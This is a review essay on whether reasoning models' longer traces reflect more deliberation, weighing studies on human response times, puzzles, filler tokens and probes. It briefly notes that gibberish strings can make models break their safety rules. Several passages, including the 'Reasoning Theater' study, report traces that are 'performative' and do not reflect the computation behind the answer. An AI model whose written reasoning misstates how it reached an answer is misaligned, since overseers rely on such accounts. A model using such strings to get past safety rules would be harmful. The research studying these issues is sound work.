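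The experiment used 1,854 people, who each judged 15 pairs of posts, and six models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. When the two posts contained equally offensive language, people took about 31% longer. All six models also wrote more, from 51% more for Gemini to 306% more for the small model Qwen 3.5 9B. The human figure may be lower partly because reading the posts and clicking take time whether the choice is easy or hard.

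For single decisions, the correlation between a person's time and a model's trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson grouped the decisions by the combination of language in the two posts and compared the averages. The 28 groups averaged nearly a thousand decisions each, so most of the differences between fast and slow people canceled out. The high correlations mean that the same kinds of choice slow down both people and models, but a trace's length only weakly predicts how long a particular person will take over a particular pair.

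This task is useful because it has no correct answer, so nobody could have rewarded these models for getting it right. Davidson also kept the posts similar in length. Gemini's summaries of its reasoning mentioned replies and likes more often when both posts contained the same slur, which fits the idea that it used secondary details when the main one didn't distinguish the posts. But people take longer over any close choice, so their extra time doesn't prove that they were deliberating.

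### The exchange in PNAS

In early 2026, PNAS published three letters objecting to de Varda and colleagues' conclusions, each with a reply. Hu and Wang summarize the exchange.

Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and compared them to a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel twenty miles than ten, but an engineer who studied the bird wouldn't learn how an engine works. De Varda and colleagues accepted that their result isn't evidence about the steps people and models go through. They replied that the agreement still needs an explanation, and proposed one at what psychologists call the rational level, which concerns what a problem requires of anyone who solves it efficiently. A sum with three numbers needs more work than a sum with two, whoever does it, so two very different systems that are both good at sums might distribute their effort similarly.

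This seems right, but it weakens the result less than it might appear to, because LeCun's claim was about whether effort grows with difficulty, not whether models and brains use the same mechanism. The correlation is the relevant evidence for his claim.

In the second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) gave six of the seven tasks to gpt-oss-120b at five settings of "reasoning effort", one of which removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They argue that if the model had been using tokens as people use time, taking tokens away should have made it less accurate. They also compared 12 sums and found that the model wrote about as much for two-digit numbers as for single digits, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. Models sometimes wrote long traces even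 for sums like 2 + 2.

Vankov and colleagues think the correlation comes from training. Developers train reasoning models on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, so a model may learn to write more when a problem resembles the hard ones, even though it doesn't need the extra text.

De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and varies with several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. They attributed the long traces for 2 + 2 to a minimum length. A model might write some text for even the easiest problem and still write more as problems get harder.

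The setting with no trace is the strongest part of Vankov and colleagues' case. If gpt-oss-120b gets most of these problems right without writing anything first, it can evidently solve them in a single pass or close to it and doesn't need the trace, whereas a person who takes half a minute to work out 17 × 24 needs that time. But this also makes the correlation harder to explain. A model that doesn't need its trace could write the same amount every time, and these models wrote more for the problems that people find hard.

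In the third letter, Y. Hu suggests that traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that makes a good continuation more likely without recording the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can follow difficulty even if the trace isn't an accurate record. The correlation uses only the length of the traces, not their content. They compare traces to what people report when they think aloud, which is also an incomplete guide to how they reached an answer. De Varda had already told MIT News that R1's traces often contain errors and nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't happen in words.

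De Varda and colleagues argued that their result counts against the view that humanlike thinking requires a system built to manipulate symbols. Vankov and colleagues also rejected this broader conclusion. Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models have learned to manipulate symbols internally, so the result can't settle whether humanlike thinking requires such a system.

### Does the effort setting change anything?

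Hu and Wang ran a similar experiment to test whether a model's agreement with people depends on the effort setting. If more effort made a model reason more like people, the correlation should rise from low to high effort. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three effort settings on the same six tasks.

The average correlation within tasks was about 0.51 at all three settings. Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors of about 2.4, meaning the results were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting had no effect on the correlation as if it had one. By convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is inconclusive.

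A bigger problem is that the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. In arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low, and on the other tasks the differences were small compared with those between tasks. Hu and Wang write that a steady correlation would be uninformative if the setting didn't alter the traces, but they also treat the weak effect as a finding in itself. In their view, the setting limits how much a model may write, like a time limit on an exam that most students finish early. This may well be true of these two models, but it means the experiment didn't really test what happens when a model is made to think more or less.

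It also weakens part of Vankov and colleagues' argument. They expected accuracy to change with effort, but on most tasks a higher effort setting may have added too few tokens to make a difference. Their test without any trace doesn't have this problem.

### What makes a sum harder

The more informative part of Hu and Wang's study goes back to arithmetic. They compared sums that differ in one respect known to slow people down:

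- subtraction instead of addition;
- a carry, as in 36 + 59, instead of none, as in 36 + 52;
- three numbers instead of two;
- two-digit numbers instead of single digits.

With two ways of writing the sums, two models and three effort settings, this makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 comparisons. In 47 of them, the models wrote more for the kind of sum that takes people longer. In the exception, gpt-oss-20b wrote almost the same amount for both kinds.

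The 48 comparisons aren't independent, since the three settings produced nearly the same traces. A more realistic count is 16, and at low and medium effort all 16 matched the human pattern. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 65,536. The 16 comparisons use overlapping sums, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still a poor explanation.

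But two of the four differences have a simpler explanation. Models often restate a problem before solving it, and a sum with three numbers takes longer to restate than one with two. The same goes for two-digit numbers written out as words. Carrying is a better test, because 36 + 59, which needs a carry, is no longer than 36 + 52, which doesn't. Carrying slowed people down reliably when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. gpt-oss-120b followed the same pattern, with a reliable difference for digits at every setting. The smaller model didn't match the pattern as well, and with both models combined the effect for digits wasn't quite statistically significant. So the carry comparison supports de Varda and colleagues, but only for one model and with a modest effect.

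Vankov and colleagues had found about the same number of tokens for single-digit and two-digit sums, but they used only 12 problems. Both results could be correct if the difference is real but small.

### Learned in training or decided on the spot?

Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns in training how much to write for each kind of problem, rather than working it out while answering. They call this a "compiled" account and compare the model to a skilled person who approaches a problem in much the same way even when given more time.

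Their main support comes from an earlier study of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the output of a larger one. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested six models that had learned to copy R1's traces. The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about a person who copies the elegant walk of the people of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk normally. These are the average correlations with human response times on the six tasks:

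| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary models, told to think step by step | 0.53 |
| Six corresponding models that copied R1's traces | 0.34 |

The copies usually solved more problems than the ordinary models did, but the length of their traces matched human times less closely. Hu and colleagues compared the number of tokens each model used per correct answer:

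tokens per correct answer = average number of tokens ÷ accuracy

This was about 2.44 times as high for the copies as for the corresponding ordinary models. The researchers conclude that a copy lengthens everything it writes by the same factor, whether the problem is easy or hard. But the calculation uses averages for whole models, so it can't show that the factor is the same for every problem.

These figures are a serious problem for Vankov and colleagues' explanation. The copies were trained in exactly the way that is supposed to produce the correlation, on examples in which R1 had written more for harder problems. If imitating such examples were enough, the copies should have matched people about as well as R1 did.

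These results also don't fit neatly with the view that reinforcement learning creates the agreement. Ordinary models reached 0.53 and V3 reached 0.56, so most of the agreement was there in models that never had R1's training. An ordinary model asked to write out its steps already writes more of them for a harder problem, even though the request is the same each time.

Learning in training and deciding on the spot also aren't entirely separate. After training, a model's parameters are fixed, and everything it does follows from them and the text so far. It may have learned a table of typical lengths, so that it writes 300 tokens for anything that looks like a syllogism. It could equally have learned a rule for stopping, such as continuing until every number in the sum has been used. A model with a stopping rule would still respond to each problem as it went along, because the probability of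 the token that ends the trace depends on what the model has already written. Both kinds of model could have the same correlation with human times at every effort setting, so Hu and Wang's results can't tell them apart.

### Which attempts last longest?

Even if people and models agree on which problems deserve more time, they may differ in when they give up. Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) examines this using public data from de Varda and colleagues. (Wang, of the University of Hong Kong, is not Hu's coauthor Tianhong Wang.) The main test uses 400 ARC puzzles and 4,091 human attempts to solve them.

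Trace length again rose with the time people took, but only weakly. Across five reasoning models, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. DeepSeek-V3 had no separate trace, so Wang counted all the tokens in its answers and found almost no correlation (−0.05). V3 had matched people well on the other tasks, but it solved only 18 of these puzzles.

Wang then compared attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. A simple comparison of averages would be misleading here, because hard puzzles take longer and also defeat more people. Suppose ten people try an easy puzzle and ten try a hard one:

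| Puzzle | Succeeded | Average time | Failed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 people | 40 seconds | 2 people | 30 seconds |
| Hard | 2 people | 120 seconds | 8 people | 90 seconds |

On each puzzle, the people who succeeded took a third longer than those who failed. But across both puzzles, successful attempts averaged 56 seconds and failed ones 78, because most failures were on the hard puzzle. A researcher who looked only at the combined averages would conclude that people take longer when they fail.

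The analysis uses item fixed effects to remove differences in speed between puzzles. It gives each puzzle its own baseline and compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same puzzle. The remaining difference in speed is between successful and failed attempts.

For people, successful and failed attempts lasted almost equally long in the raw data, but on the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. For the models, by contrast, failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than successful attempts at the same puzzle. In the raw data, the failed traces were more than twice as long, so most of the raw gap came from the difficulty of the puzzles.

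When people fail ARC puzzles, they seem to give up early on some and work hard on others. People solve these puzzles by filling in a grid on the screen, and Wang counted the changes each person made. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes and the slowest quarter had 79. In successful attempts, the number of changes accounted for about half of the extra time.

The models' failed traces also contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. Models often keep writing when they get stuck, whereas a person may stop.

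The evidence about models is weaker than the evidence about people because each model tried each puzzle only once. Wang could compare different models on the same puzzle, but couldn't check whether a given model does worse on a puzzle when it writes more. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared many models and found that abler ones tended to write longer traces, especially on harder tests. This counts against the possibility that Wang's pattern appears simply because weak models write more. The four models with the most data also failed most of the puzzles, with success rates from about 5% for Qwen's QwQ-32B to 20% for R1.

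The pattern doesn't hold for every task. On the intuitive problems, the results for people and models went in the same direction as on ARC, though less clearly for people. On the relational problems, when Wang analyzed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. A joint analysis found a difference between the groups, but each model made only five to eight mistakes, too few for a firm conclusion.

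Wang explains the ARC results with a rule from the theory of rational choice, by which it is worth continuing as long as the following is positive:

value of another step = expected improvement in the answer − cost of the step

Two solvers can agree that a puzzle is hard but differ on whether to continue, because one may expect more from another step or find it less of a burden. For people, extra time means more effort and boredom. In the training that DeepSeek describes for R1-Zero, a correct answer earned the same reward whether the response took 500 tokens or 30,000, so there was no penalty for another step up to the length limit. Training of this kind does little to discourage a model from continuing while there is any chance of improving its answer.

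Training of this kind can't be the whole explanation, since V3 also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong. Wang proposes measuring the value of the extra steps directly by giving the same model the same problem many times, each time with a randomly chosen token limit, and making it answer when it reaches the limit. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, writing more would be useful on average, even though some long attempts fail. If accuracy leveled off while the traces kept growing, the additional text would be contributing very little.

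## Does a longer reasoning trace mean more deliberation?

Reasoning models suggest a simple reply to the argument from constant time. Each token of a trace takes about the same amount of computation, but the models tend to write more tokens for problems people find hard. Those problems therefore get more computation in total by LeCun's own formula, which multiplies computation per token by the number of tokens.

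In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues denied that the varying length of traces amounts to computation that adapts to the problem, and pointed out that even early versions of ChatGPT gave answers of different lengths. A request for a long poem also gets a long answer, but that doesn't mean the request is a hard problem.

"The model thinks longer about harder problems" combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

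- Extra tokens supply computation that the model can use.
- The content of those tokens affects the answer.
- The number of tokens follows the difficulty of the problem.

The reply to the argument from constant time works only if the extra computation is useful and the trace gets longer as problems get harder. Whether the trace's content matters is a separate question, about whether the model works through the steps it writes down.

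### The case against calling it thinking

In a 2026 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues accept that writing a trace makes models more accurate, but deny that a reader can rely on the trace to learn how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek had drawn attention to an "aha moment", in which its model wrote "aha" partway through a solution and changed course. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when a person says "aha", something has just changed in the person's mind, whereas a model's next forward pass differs from the last one only in having one more token in its input.

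This is right about the mechanics, but one token can greatly change what the model writes next. After writing "wait", the model is much more likely to write a correction, whatever led it to write the word.

They suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt, one that the model has learned to write for itself because it makes a right answer more likely:

probability of a right answer given task + added text > probability of a right answer given the task alone

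This inequality can hold even if the added text makes no sense to people. Strings of gibberish can get models to break their safety rules, for example. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, DeepSeek's model became less accurate when the company retrained it to write readable English. They speculate that a trace brings an unfamiliar problem closer to the ones in the training data. If so, the trace's length would depend on how unfamiliar the problem is, and not necessarily on how much computation it requires.

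### Mazes with a known difficulty

That idea is hard to test on a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what it was trained on. For *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod, Stechly, Kambhampati and a fourth colleague therefore trained a small transformer from scratch on mazes.

Their measure of difficulty comes from A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding the shortest route. A* keeps a list of the cells it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest score:

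score = steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

The estimate is the number of rows and columns still to cross, ignoring walls. A cell five steps from the start, with three rows and four columns left to cross, scores 12. If walls block the promising cells, A* has to go back and try others, so the number of operations measures how hard a maze is for this method.

The researchers trained the model on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each followed by a text record of every A* operation and then by the route. Wilson's algorithm generated all the mazes. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the model found a correct route 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more operations. On two kinds of maze built by other methods, trace length was no longer related to the number of A* operations.

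The model did worst on grids with no walls, where any route that heads toward the goal will do. It gave a valid route for only 5 of 100. On some of the easiest, it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens without giving a route. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, and that the agreement on familiar mazes comes from approximate recall.

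The study proves that trace length does not always track difficulty, but its case for recall is weaker. Palod and colleagues write that if the lengths of the model's traces and A*'s traces were correlated, they would closely match. That is too strict, since traces always twice as long as A*'s would be perfectly correlated with them in length but never match. The main text shows scatter plots but gives no correlation coefficients.

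Empty grids are also an odd test of wasted effort. A model that fails 95 times out of 100 has no working method for that kind of grid, so it isn't solving an easy problem slowly. An empty grid isn't necessarily easy for A* either. Every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal lies on some shortest route and gets the same score, so A* may examine many of them unless it has a good rule for breaking ties.

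The results on familiar kinds of mazes reflect better on the model than the paper suggests. The test mazes were new, so the model couldn't have stored their traces, yet it solved four-fifths of them and wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps. It seems to have learned a procedure that works only for one kind of maze. The model was also trained purely by imitation. Models trained to imitate R1 match human response times less closely than R1 does, so a model trained by reinforcement learning might do better on mazes too.

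### Puzzles that grow until the models fail

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found a different mismatch in large commercial models. They used four puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks, or 31 with five disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The others were Blocksworld, River Crossing and a puzzle about swapping colored checkers. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

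"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. R1 and Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens. The traces grew with the puzzles at first, but became shorter close to the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero, although most were well below the limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smallest for Claude. When the prompt included the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, so that models only had to follow the steps, they still failed at about the same size.

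If trace length measured effort, and effort followed difficulty, the traces should have kept growing. Critics replied that the tests were at fault.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment on "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate that each move takes about eight tokens, so a 13-disk solution of 8,191 moves would take about 65,500 tokens, which is over the output limit. In a later version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the sizes above 12 disks and replied that the models began to fail at seven or eight. A full solution for eight disks takes only about 2,000 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

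That answers the question for eight disks but not for the largest towers. The prompt required the models' traces to include the complete list of moves for every solution they considered. With 12 disks, one list takes about 33,000 tokens, so a list in the trace and another in the answer would together exceed the limit. Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote, argues that the models' behavior reflects some awareness of such limits. A model that stops because the list won't fit would leave a short trace on a large puzzle.

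River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes too, but noted that the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

**Accumulated slips.** Khan and colleagues calculate that a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would complete all 8,191 moves only 44% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues answered by having R1 always choose the most probable token, which removes random slips, and it still failed at eight disks. This isn't a complete answer, because the most probable token can be wrong. A better one is that Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95%, the same rate of slips would give

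0.95^(255/31) ≈ 66%

with eight disks, but Claude's traces at that size contained almost no correct solutions. As with o1-preview's long plans, a constant rate of slips can't explain so steep a fall.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, objects that such puzzles test "computer-like algorithm-following" more than the kind of reasoning mathematics requires. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, welcomed Apple's results in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also make mistakes on puzzles with eight disks.

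People can also give up early on puzzles they can't solve, as some who failed the ARC puzzles seem to have done. The shorter traces are therefore good evidence that trace length stops increasing with difficulty once a puzzle is too hard for a model to solve, but we can't infer much from them about what the model was doing on the smaller puzzles it solved.

Part of the drop can also come from measuring effort by total tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had a model solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, and total tokens again fell from about eight disks on. But an attempt that fails at an early stage ends there, so it uses few tokens. The paper describes the average number of tokens per stage as a steadier measure of effort and reports that it reflects the difficulty of the whole puzzle.

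Newer models collapse at higher levels of difficulty than earlier ones did. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the Tower of Hanoi at increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level, every model failed completely except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level, and no model passed the fifth. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a similar split on logical proofs. By one of its measures, Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on the longer problems, while GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest.

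These retests measured accuracy, not trace length. Bubeck, of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that models "starting with GPT-5.5" no longer have the problem Apple found, but added that it would be interesting to revisit those results. Kambhampati calls the point of collapse a model's "inference horizon" and expects training on more examples to push it outward. It is not yet known whether the newest models' traces still shrink as the models approach that point.

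### Do extra tokens help whatever they contain?

Users of many current models can choose how much the model writes before answering, and this can greatly change how many problems it solves. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of them with reasoning off, 92 at low effort, and 96 at medium effort. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of 300 logic puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many at the highest effort as with no reasoning, even though 35% of its attempts at the highest effort timed out or failed with an error.

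More tokens don't always help. The Claude models in the maze test solved between two and six mazes at every setting, and Claude Sonnet fell from six to two when reasoning was switched on. If a model misreads the walls in a picture, writing more about them may not help.

Effort settings change both how many tokens a model writes and what it writes, so they can't show which of the two helps. Experiments with filler tokens can separate them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman replaced the chain of thought with a string of dots. Quanta Magazine reports that the dots could work as well as readable steps. Merrill, who also proved many of the theorems about written steps, told the magazine that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is "meaningful in any sense".

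Dots help in the same way as the numbers from 1 to 300 that Greenblatt added to Gemini's prompts. Together, these results are the clearest evidence that extra tokens provide useful computation regardless of their content.

Dots can't do everything that written steps can. In the pointer-following puzzle, each number the model writes is a result that the next pass can start from. A dot carries no result, so adding dots lets the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

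Extra text can also help with tasks that need no reasoning. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Writing more before answering let them recover up to 65% of the facts they had missed. This fits Kambhampati's comparison of a trace to a person mumbling to jog their memory. It also means that improvement from writing more isn't, on its own, evidence that a model is deliberating.

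### Does the content matter?

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group tested this by training models on incorrect or irrelevant traces instead of correct ones. These models did no worse on a formal reasoning task than models trained on correct traces. A model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave a correct solution.

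So a model can benefit from learning to write a trace even if the trace has nothing to do with the problem. But training on irrelevant traces would also teach a model to ignore them, since they never help predict the solution. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on relevant traces ignores them.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested models that had ordinary training. They used five open models, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss families, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. After a model had written a trace, they gave it the question again with either that trace or some other text of the same length, and made it answer immediately. These are the changes in accuracy compared with no trace:

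| Text before the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the benefit came from content that fit the question and was in the right order. The amount of computation alone doesn't explain this, because all four texts were the same length and the model did about the same amount of computation for each.

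Some of that benefit may come from the models copying the answer, which a trace often states toward the end. Accuracy rose fastest between 60% and 100% of the way through the trace. Still, the results are hard to explain if any text would help these models equally.

How much a trace's content matters also depends on the problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took traces that had led to a right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They measured how often the model followed the false step to a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, did so in 3.9% of cases on school math problems, 22.3% on general exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

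The school problems had altered numbers and the other two sets had altered statements, so the kind of error might have explained the difference. To check this, Jia and Mu also altered numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5% of those continuations ended in a wrong answer. They conclude that a trace has little effect on the answer when a problem is easy for the model, but that the answer depends on it when the problem is hard.

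However, a model can also recover from a false step by using the trace and catching the error. If a problem mentions three apples and someone changes the 3 to a 7 halfway through the solution, a careful reader will notice and change it back. False steps also did less damage in a small model that had learned from R1, which Jia and Mu attribute to its tendency to check its own work. On this measure, a model that checks every line against the question would look much like one that ignores its trace.

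### Writing past the answer

If parts of a trace don't contribute to the answer, a model may settle on its answer long before it stops writing. *Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 study by Goodfire, a company that examines how AI models work internally, looked for the moment when this happens. The researchers trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal numbers, and ran them at every point in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They also interrupted the models and forced them to answer. For comparison, another language model read the trace so far and guessed which answer it was heading toward.

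On easier exam questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, well before the reader could. In one history question, the probe predicted an answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and discussed every option several times. Goodfire calls such text "performative". On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started with low accuracy and improved together, as expected if the model was still working out the answer.

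When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the harder science questions, they saved 33% with no loss of accuracy, so R1 needed a larger share of its trace when the questions were harder. Total trace length is a poor measure of how much reasoning R1 needed, because it includes text R1 could have left out.

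The probe itself may have partly put the answer together, because it combined internal numbers from all the tokens so far. A simpler probe that looked at one token at a time reached at most about 32% accuracy, when guessing would give 25%. The forced answers are better evidence because the model produces them itself, and they were also often right early on.

Goodfire also found that words such as "wait" and "aha" appeared twice as often in responses where the probe's confidence was low as in those where it was high, so they aren't just a habit of style. But a particular "wait" didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction, which supports Kambhampati and colleagues' warning against reading each one as a sudden insight, or "aha moment".

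Extra text sometimes leads a model away from the right answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define a question's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest opening part of its trace that lets it answer correctly. They tested this by cutting traces off after every line and adding the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." When a model continues past the point where it could answer correctly, they call it verbose overthinking if the model keeps its right answer and harmful overthinking if it ends up wrong.

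Most of the tests combine questions with pictures. The models needed no trace for many of the questions they solved, although they usually wrote a long one. On MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, a model called R1-VL got 26.2% right with no trace and 52.8% with its full trace. It would have reached 68.5% if it had always stopped at the first point where its answer was right, so on many questions it had a right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one.

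That last figure overstates what the model knew. Only someone who already has the right answer can stop at the first right one, and a model that wavers will sometimes reach it by luck. Ten independent guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time. A model's successive answers are far from independent, so luck plays a smaller part than that, but surely some part. Caldarella and colleagues counter that models lost right answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. However, the open questions may have been harder.

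Continuing after reaching the right answer can also be useful. A model can't look up whether it is right, so checking may catch an error, just as a person who has worked out 17 × 24 may sensibly check the result even if it turns out to be correct. But this makes trace length a noisy measure of difficulty, because it includes checking and repetition as well as the work needed to find the answer.

### Can a skeptic dismiss length and still rely on constant time?

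In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues took constant time per token as a sign that a model can't be reasoning. A year later, his group warned against taking a longer trace as a sign that a model is thinking harder. These positions look inconsistent, because if a constant amount of computation is evidence against reasoning, a varying amount should be evidence for it.

A skeptic can answer that varying computation is a necessary condition for reasoning but not a sufficient one. In the same way, a car with an empty tank can't be running on gasoline, but a full tank doesn't show that the engine is on. The skeptic's position would be:

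- If a system reasons, its computation varies with the difficulty of the problem.
- So a system whose computation doesn't vary isn't reasoning.
- A system whose computation does vary may or may not be reasoning.

There is no contradiction in this, but it has a price. If reasoning always involves varying computation, the rule for updating probabilities reduces to:

probability that it reasons, given that its computation varies = probability that it reasons ÷ probability that its computation varies

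Suppose every model that reasons varies its computation, and a skeptic thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular model reasons. If half of all models that don't reason also vary their computation, the overall chance of variation is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65%, and seeing variation raises the skeptic's estimate from 30% to 46%. If 95% of them do, the estimate rises only to 31%.

The skeptic can therefore dismiss varying length as evidence of deliberation almost completely, but only by holding that nearly every language model varies its length, whether it reasons or not. Kambhampati's remark about early ChatGPT supports this claim. But if the claim is true, nearly every model that can write freely meets the necessary condition, and the argument from constant time rules out none of them. The argument applies only where a model must answer in a single token, as in the footnote's yes/no question.

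The necessary condition also has to be true. It holds for problems like the one in the footnote, where no fixed amount of computation is always enough. The sorting network and the game program that always looks four moves ahead are counterexamples for small problems.

A skeptic could say that computation must rise with difficulty, not just vary. The unfamiliar mazes and Apple's largest puzzles would then count against the models. But this standard treats trace length as meaningful, so the cases where length does follow difficulty would count in the models' favor, such as the familiar mazes, Apple's smaller puzzles and the agreement with human response times.

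The stricter condition would also exclude people. Someone who gives up on a tower of ten disks after a minute may have spent less time on it than on a tower of five, but that is no reason to think they solved the smaller one without reasoning.

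## Does the System 1 and System 2 distinction fit language models?

The success or failure of the argument from constant time doesn't settle whether the label "System 1" suits language models. That depends largely on what people mean by the label, and AI researchers use it in at least three ways.

### Three uses of the labels

Kambhampati calls language models a pseudo System 1 and associates planning and reasoning with System 2. Riedmiller, who defends this division, imagines a model that adds up small household bills correctly but returns 66 for 6 + 58. A person who makes such a mistake by answering quickly can slow down and work out the sum, but a model that has learned only patterns has no other method. The example fits the models of 2023 better than reasoning models, which can write out a sum and check it.

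Surveys more often use the distinction to contrast different models or different ways of answering. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) describes language models as moving from System 1 toward slower, more deliberate System 2 reasoning. The review *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* links human-like biases to System 1 and chain of thought to System 2, but leaves open whether the underlying processes are like human ones.

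In the third use, the terms are only an analogy. Roitman uses them as a "conceptual analogy" for sorting AI systems by computational profile, such as whether they need one pass or many, and says they imply nothing about human-like thinking. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) likewise calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic".

Under these uses, GPT-4 is a System 1 for Kambhampati and a System 2 for Roitman, although both describe the same token-by-token loop. Roitman calls GPT-4, Claude and Llama "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write their answers token by token. He reserves System 1 for specialized programs that make a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one or a few passes. Roitman's usage is harmless as a way of sorting software, but we can't infer from it whether a model reasons.

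### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Psychologists often study intuitive thinking with questions that invite a particular mistake. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, since the bat then costs $1.05. A set of such questions is called a cognitive reflection test. Psychologists usually infer that people who answer "10 cents" went with their first thought and people who answer "5 cents" stopped to think.

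Hagendorff and colleagues gave 150 problems of this kind to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and a few of the problems to each of 455 people. The famous questions were probably in the models' training data, so the researchers used new versions. Fifty resembled the bat and ball problem, fifty resembled a puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, and fifty described something that keeps doubling. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full after 59 days, but it is tempting to answer 30.

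| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (curie, a smaller version) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, mostly because they didn't understand the questions well enough to be misled by them. As models grew, they understood the questions better and gave the tempting answer more often, but ChatGPT largely avoided it.

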